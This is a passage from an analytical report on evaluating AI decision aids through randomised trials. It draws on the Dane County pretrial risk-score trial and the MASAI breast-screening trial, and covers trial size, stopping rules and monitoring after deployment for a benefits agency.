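The cancellation requires that the advice affect people's conduct only through the judge's decision. Someone who hears in court that a computer rated them low-risk might behave differently. Ben-Michael and colleagues assume that arrestees did not know whether the judge had the score, but Urban Milwaukee's *Algorithms Can Decide Pre-Trial Jail* describes a Dane County hearing where the court commissioner announced that he would "go along with the Public Safety Assessment". The effect on conduct was probably small, but it could be larger in a benefits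 trial, for example if some claimants withdraw their requests after receiving a letter saying that an AI flagged them.

### The Dane County trial

The trial ran from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. Clerks gave the judge a printout of the score if the case number was even (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*). The score uses an arrestee's age and criminal history to rate the risks of missing a court date, committing a new crime and committing a new violent crime. A fixed formula turns these ratings into a recommendation. The judge also had a police officer's account of the arrest and sometimes heard about the arrestee's job and family.

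Ben-Michael and colleagues analysed 1,891 first arrests. The judge agreed with the recommendation in 75.5% of cases when shown the score and in about 70% without it, a difference of 5.6 percentage points. A manager who saw only the 75.5% figure might therefore overestimate how much the score influenced the judge.

Imai and colleagues give enough counts, from a slightly earlier version of the data, to calculate the change in errors by hand. Here an error means a signature bond followed by a new crime, or bail for someone who would not have committed a new crime.

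| | Score withheld | Score shown | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All cases | 943 | 948 | |
| Cash bail | 238 (25.2%) | 243 (25.6%) | +0.4 points |
| Signature bond, then a new crime | 211 (22.4%) | 202 (21.3%) | −1.1 points |
| Signature bond, no new crime | 494 (52.4%) | 503 (53.1%) | +0.7 points |

Unnecessary bail fell by 0.7 points (0.4 − 1.1), and the two kinds of error together fell by about 1.7 points, calculated from unrounded figures. Chance could easily produce a change of this size, since the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 9 points to a rise of 5.5. Ben-Michael and colleagues adjust for the arrestees' characteristics and also find no significant change. They call their estimates relatively precise and conclude that the score did not improve the judge's decisions. By the simpler calculation, though, the interim data could not rule out a useful improvement or a harmful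 effect.

The researchers also tried to identify which arrestees' scores the judge should see. Showing the score helped only for people with fairly high ratings on every risk, and limiting it to them would have cut errors by just one percentage point.

The trial had no cases decided by the score alone, so the score's performance is harder to estimate. If following the score would have meant releasing someone on whom the judge imposed bail, nobody knows what that person would have done after release. Ben-Michael and colleagues therefore calculate the best and worst results consistent with the data. Even in the best case, following the score alone would have led to significantly more unnecessary bail than the judge's decisions did. For non-white arrestees, it would also have led to significantly more errors in total.

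For all arrestees together, the comparison of total errors between the judge and the score depends on how much harm each kind of error does. The judge clearly did better if unnecessary bail does at least 1.78 times as much harm as a release followed by a new crime. At the lower ratios the researchers tried, neither was clearly better.

Ben-Michael and colleagues ran the same comparison with Llama 3, an open language model from Meta, and it too would have imposed far more unnecessary bail. According to the 2024 draft of their paper, the model received 12 facts about each arrestee but not the police officer's account. Current models are much stronger, so the result is weak evidence about them. But a better model with the same 12 facts would still lack information that the judge had.

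### One judge, half of the cases

Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, point out that the trial had only one judge, who saw the score in only half of the cases. People prefer to decide consistently, so a judge who often decides without the score may get used to ignoring it. In one of their models, the judge follows the score only if it has appeared in more than a certain share of earlier cases. If that share is 60%, a trial that shows the score half of the time would find no effect, even though showing it every time would change many decisions.

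In their other models, the judge responds less after seeing too many high-risk ratings or too many mistakes. A supplier's choice of threshold could therefore change how much attention staff pay to every later case. These models describe possible behaviour and are not findings about the Dane County judge, who did move towards the score. Imai and colleagues also checked and found no sign that the advice in one case affected decisions in others.

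A larger agency can test for such effects by randomising at two levels. It first assigns officers at random to see the advice on none, half or all of their cases. For officers in the half group, it then picks at random which cases come with advice. If officers who always see the advice use it differently from those who see it on half of their cases, the agency should rely on the results from the first group, because that group's conditions are closer to normal use.

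### The full results

The 2025 analysis used about 40% of the cases in the trial. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) summarised the outcomes for the whole trial. The score changed some decisions. Among people rated 5 out of 6 for new crime, 45% got a signature bond when the court had the score and 58% when it did not. But 28% of arrestees committed a new crime with the score in use and 27% without it, and the trial found no significant difference in missed court dates, days in jail or racial fairness.

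Griffin and colleagues suggest two likely reasons. First, the score separated high-risk from low-risk people poorly, since those with high ratings missed court only slightly more often than those with low ones. Second, bail had little effect on people's behavior. They estimate that the judge's choice affected the conduct of only about 5% of arrestees, who would misbehave on a signature bond but not on bail.

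The second reason also reveals a weakness in how Ben-Michael and colleagues count errors. They treat bail as the right decision for anyone who would commit a crime on a signature bond, even someone who would pay the bail and commit the same crime. They acknowledge that the right decision may depend on what a person would do both on bail and on a signature bond, but measuring that requires stronger assumptions. An agency should therefore measure the harm it wants to prevent as well as the accuracy of its decisions. For example, more accurate fraud flags do little good if the officers who receive them have no effective way to stop the fraud.

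### The MASAI breast-screening trial

In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every screening mammogram. The MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to this standard procedure or to one in which an AI first scored the images from 1 to 10. One radiologist read images scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The AI also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. The trial's main purpose was to check that the new procedure did not lead to more interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a normal screening result and the next screening.

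*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom, Josefsson and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results. The table also includes the detection rates from *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* and the workload from Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

| | Two radiologists | AI-supported reading |
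|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 5.0 | 6.4 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.76 | 1.55 |
| Share of cancers found at screening (sensitivity) | 73.8% | 80.5% |
| Share of healthy women cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Radiologists' reading work | 100 | 56 |

Before the trial, the researchers decided to accept the new procedure if it raised interval cancers by less than 20%. It passed, with a confidence interval from 35% fewer to 18% more. There were 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without it, a difference that could easily be chance, though Lund University describes it as fewer missed cancers. The case for the AI procedure is that it found more cancers with 44% less reading work and did not meaningfully increase the number missed.

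The extra detections are harder to interpret. The AI procedure found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but interval cancers fell by only about 0.2 per 1,000, so most of the extra cancers would not otherwise have been found within two years. Some may have been dangerous cancers that the radiologists caught early, and others may never have caused harm. The higher sensitivity does not show which, because finding harmless cancers raises it too. According to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a real benefit is more likely, because most of the extra cancers were small, invasive cancers that had not reached the lymph nodes. Later screening rounds could provide better evidence, since cancers caught early should not appear in them.

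### Why MASAI worked and Dane County did not

The AI in MASAI was much better than the Dane County bail score at picking out the cases that mattered. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, a later study of the same version of the AI, reported that 87.1% of the cancers found at screening had the top score. In Dane County, people with very different scores missed court at similar rates, and no way of presenting the score could have made up for that.

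MASAI also used the AI to divide the work. Sending most images to one radiologist saves time even if that radiologist ignores everything else the AI produces. The bail score could help only by changing the judge's mind, and it added a page to read. Its recommendations also came from a few facts in the person's record, while the judge knew more about the case.

The consequences of a good decision differed too. A radiologist who recalls a woman with cancer gives her access to tests and treatment, whereas a judge who imposes bail on the right person may not prevent anything. The tests after a recall also show whether the woman has cancer, and two years of follow-up reveal many of the cancers that radiologists missed. The MASAI researchers could therefore count both kinds of error much more directly than the Dane County researchers.

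MASAI cannot show how much of the gain in detection came from the AI's marks and how much from sending high scores to two radiologists, because the same women got both. Another study, ScreenTrustCAD, suggests that the marks are not essential. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes how two radiologists in that study read each image without seeing the AI's result, and a high AI score sent the image to a joint discussion even if neither had flagged it. This arrangement is close to the displaced protocol, and it also did better than conventional reading.

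A benefits office has the same problem with hidden outcomes as the court, but like the screening service, it can use an AI to decide how many people look at each case. Dane County's experience suggests first checking whether the AI's score separates the cases well enough to make this worthwhile.

### How many cases a trial needs

Suppose an agency's officers make errors in 10% of cases, and it wants to know whether a new protocol lowers this to 8%. The usual formula for the number of cases in each arm is:

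n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance level and the 0.84 to 80% power, which is an 80% chance of getting a significant result if the improvement is real. With p₁ = 0.10 and p₂ = 0.08, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.1636 / 0.0004, or about 3,200 cases per arm. Detecting a fall from 10% to 9% would take about 13,500 per arm, because halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of cases needed.

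These figures assume that the agency randomises individual cases. If it assigns whole officers to one protocol or the other, it needs more cases, because one officer's cases tend to have similar results. The required number is multiplied by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of cases per officer and ρ is the share of the variation in errors that comes from differences between officers. With 100 cases per officer and a ρ of 0.02, the factor is 2.98, so each arm needs about 9,600 cases and 96 officers.

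Giving each officer more cases helps only up to a point. With a ρ of 0.02, even an unlimited number of cases from one officer would provide no more information than 50 independent cases, so the agency would need at least 64 officers per arm. A smaller office has to randomise cases and accept the risk that officers carry habits from one case to the next.

Hidden outcomes greatly increase the number of cases needed. The bail trial's method calculates the change in errors from counts of releases that went well and releases that went badly, and chance affects these counts much more than it would a direct count of errors. With the variation in Dane County's data, detecting a two-point fall would take about 25,000 cases per arm, some 27 times as many as the interim analysis had. An agency that can find out the right answer in every trial case, including refusals, would need only the 3,200.

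For a large agency, checking outcomes will take the most work. DWP pays 6,400 advances in less than two days, but investigating 6,400 requests thoroughly enough to know who was honest could take months. Detecting rare errors requires even larger trials. MASAI had about 53,000 women in each arm because fewer than 2 in 1,000 developed an interval cancer.

### Conditions for stopping

An agency should write down its conditions for stopping before the trial starts, because managers who have paid for a system may find reasons to continue. Early checks need an outcome that can be measured quickly. The MASAI researchers had to wait two years to count interval cancers, but they checked much earlier that detection had not fallen. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that in this interim analysis of the first 80,033 women, radiologists found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.1 without it, and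 1.5% of women in each group had a false alarm.

Checking a trial's results repeatedly makes a false positive more likely. If a protocol has no effect and the agency tests for a significant difference five times during the trial, it has about a 14% chance of finding one at least once, compared with 5% for a single test. The agency should therefore require stronger evidence before ending a trial early because the protocol seems to work. It makes sense to require less evidence before pausing a trial over serious harm, since an unnecessary pause usually does less harm than months of wrongful refusals.

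The plan also has to cover the time between the last trial case and the results. The county memo *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance* (Clark-Bernhardt, 2019) announced that Dane County would provide the score in all eligible cases from 3 January 2020. The summary of the final results came out four years later. Until then, the county used the score without knowing whether it helped, and no longer had a comparison group of cases without it.

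### What to monitor

After the trial, the agency should keep withholding the AI's advice in a small random share of cases, such as 5%. In Dane County, most of the agreement with the score had nothing to do with seeing it, and only such a comparison could show this. The table lists the other measures, with examples of results that should lead to action.

| Measure | What to count | When to act |
|---|---|---|
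| Right and wrong overrides | Who was right in a random sample of disagreements, including refusals | Wrong overrides outnumber right ones on some type of case |
| Time per case | Median time with and without the AI's advice | Officers refuse requests faster than anyone could read the file |
| Errors by group | Wrongful refusals and wrongful payments for each group of claimants | Wrongful refusals in any group pass a limit set in advance |
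| Seeded test cases | Share of cases with known answers that officers get right | Accuracy falls further than chance would explain |
| Model changes | Results of the old and new versions on the same cases | Always, before the new version affects a decision |

The agency's response should depend on which measure shows a problem. If officers' overrides are mostly wrong on one type of case, the agency can let the AI decide those cases alone where the law allows, or give officers calibration reports that show the problem. If wrongful refusals rise in one group, the agency should stop using the AI for that group's requests and reopen recent refusals. A manager with authority to stop the system has to receive these figures directly and soon enough to act on them.

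Limits that are too tight will cause so many false alarms that managers stop responding. Suppose 40 officers each judge two seeded cases a week, or about 350 a month together, and normally get 90% right. The monthly figure would vary by chance, with a standard deviation of about 1.6 points. An alarm set at 87%, about two standard deviations below normal, would go off by chance about once in four years. But an agency that monitors ten groups of claimants with equally tight limits would get a false alarm about every five months. The agency could investigate when a figure falls two standard deviations below normal and pause the system when it falls three.

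Small groups need separate treatment because if the agency checks only 50 cases a month from one group, a rise in the error rate from 10% to 15% could easily be chance. The agency can check a larger share of that group's cases or combine several months, but combining months delays the alarm.

A new version of a model can improve on one measure but not another. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compared two versions of the AI from MASAI. The newer one gave its top score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, up from 87.1%. The share of interval cancers given the top score hardly changed (44.5%, compared with 45.0%). A hospital that installed the new version would send more detectable cancers to two radiologists, but probably no more of those that screening tends to miss. If the new version also gave the top score to more healthy women, the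 hospital would lose some of the savings in reading time.

Before the new version replaces the old one, the agency should follow the re-test on closed cases with a silent run on current ones. If the new version gives similar results and the cut-offs still send similar cases to each person, closer monitoring for a few months may be enough. A new trial is necessary if the AI takes over decisions that officers used to make or gives officers a different kind of advice.
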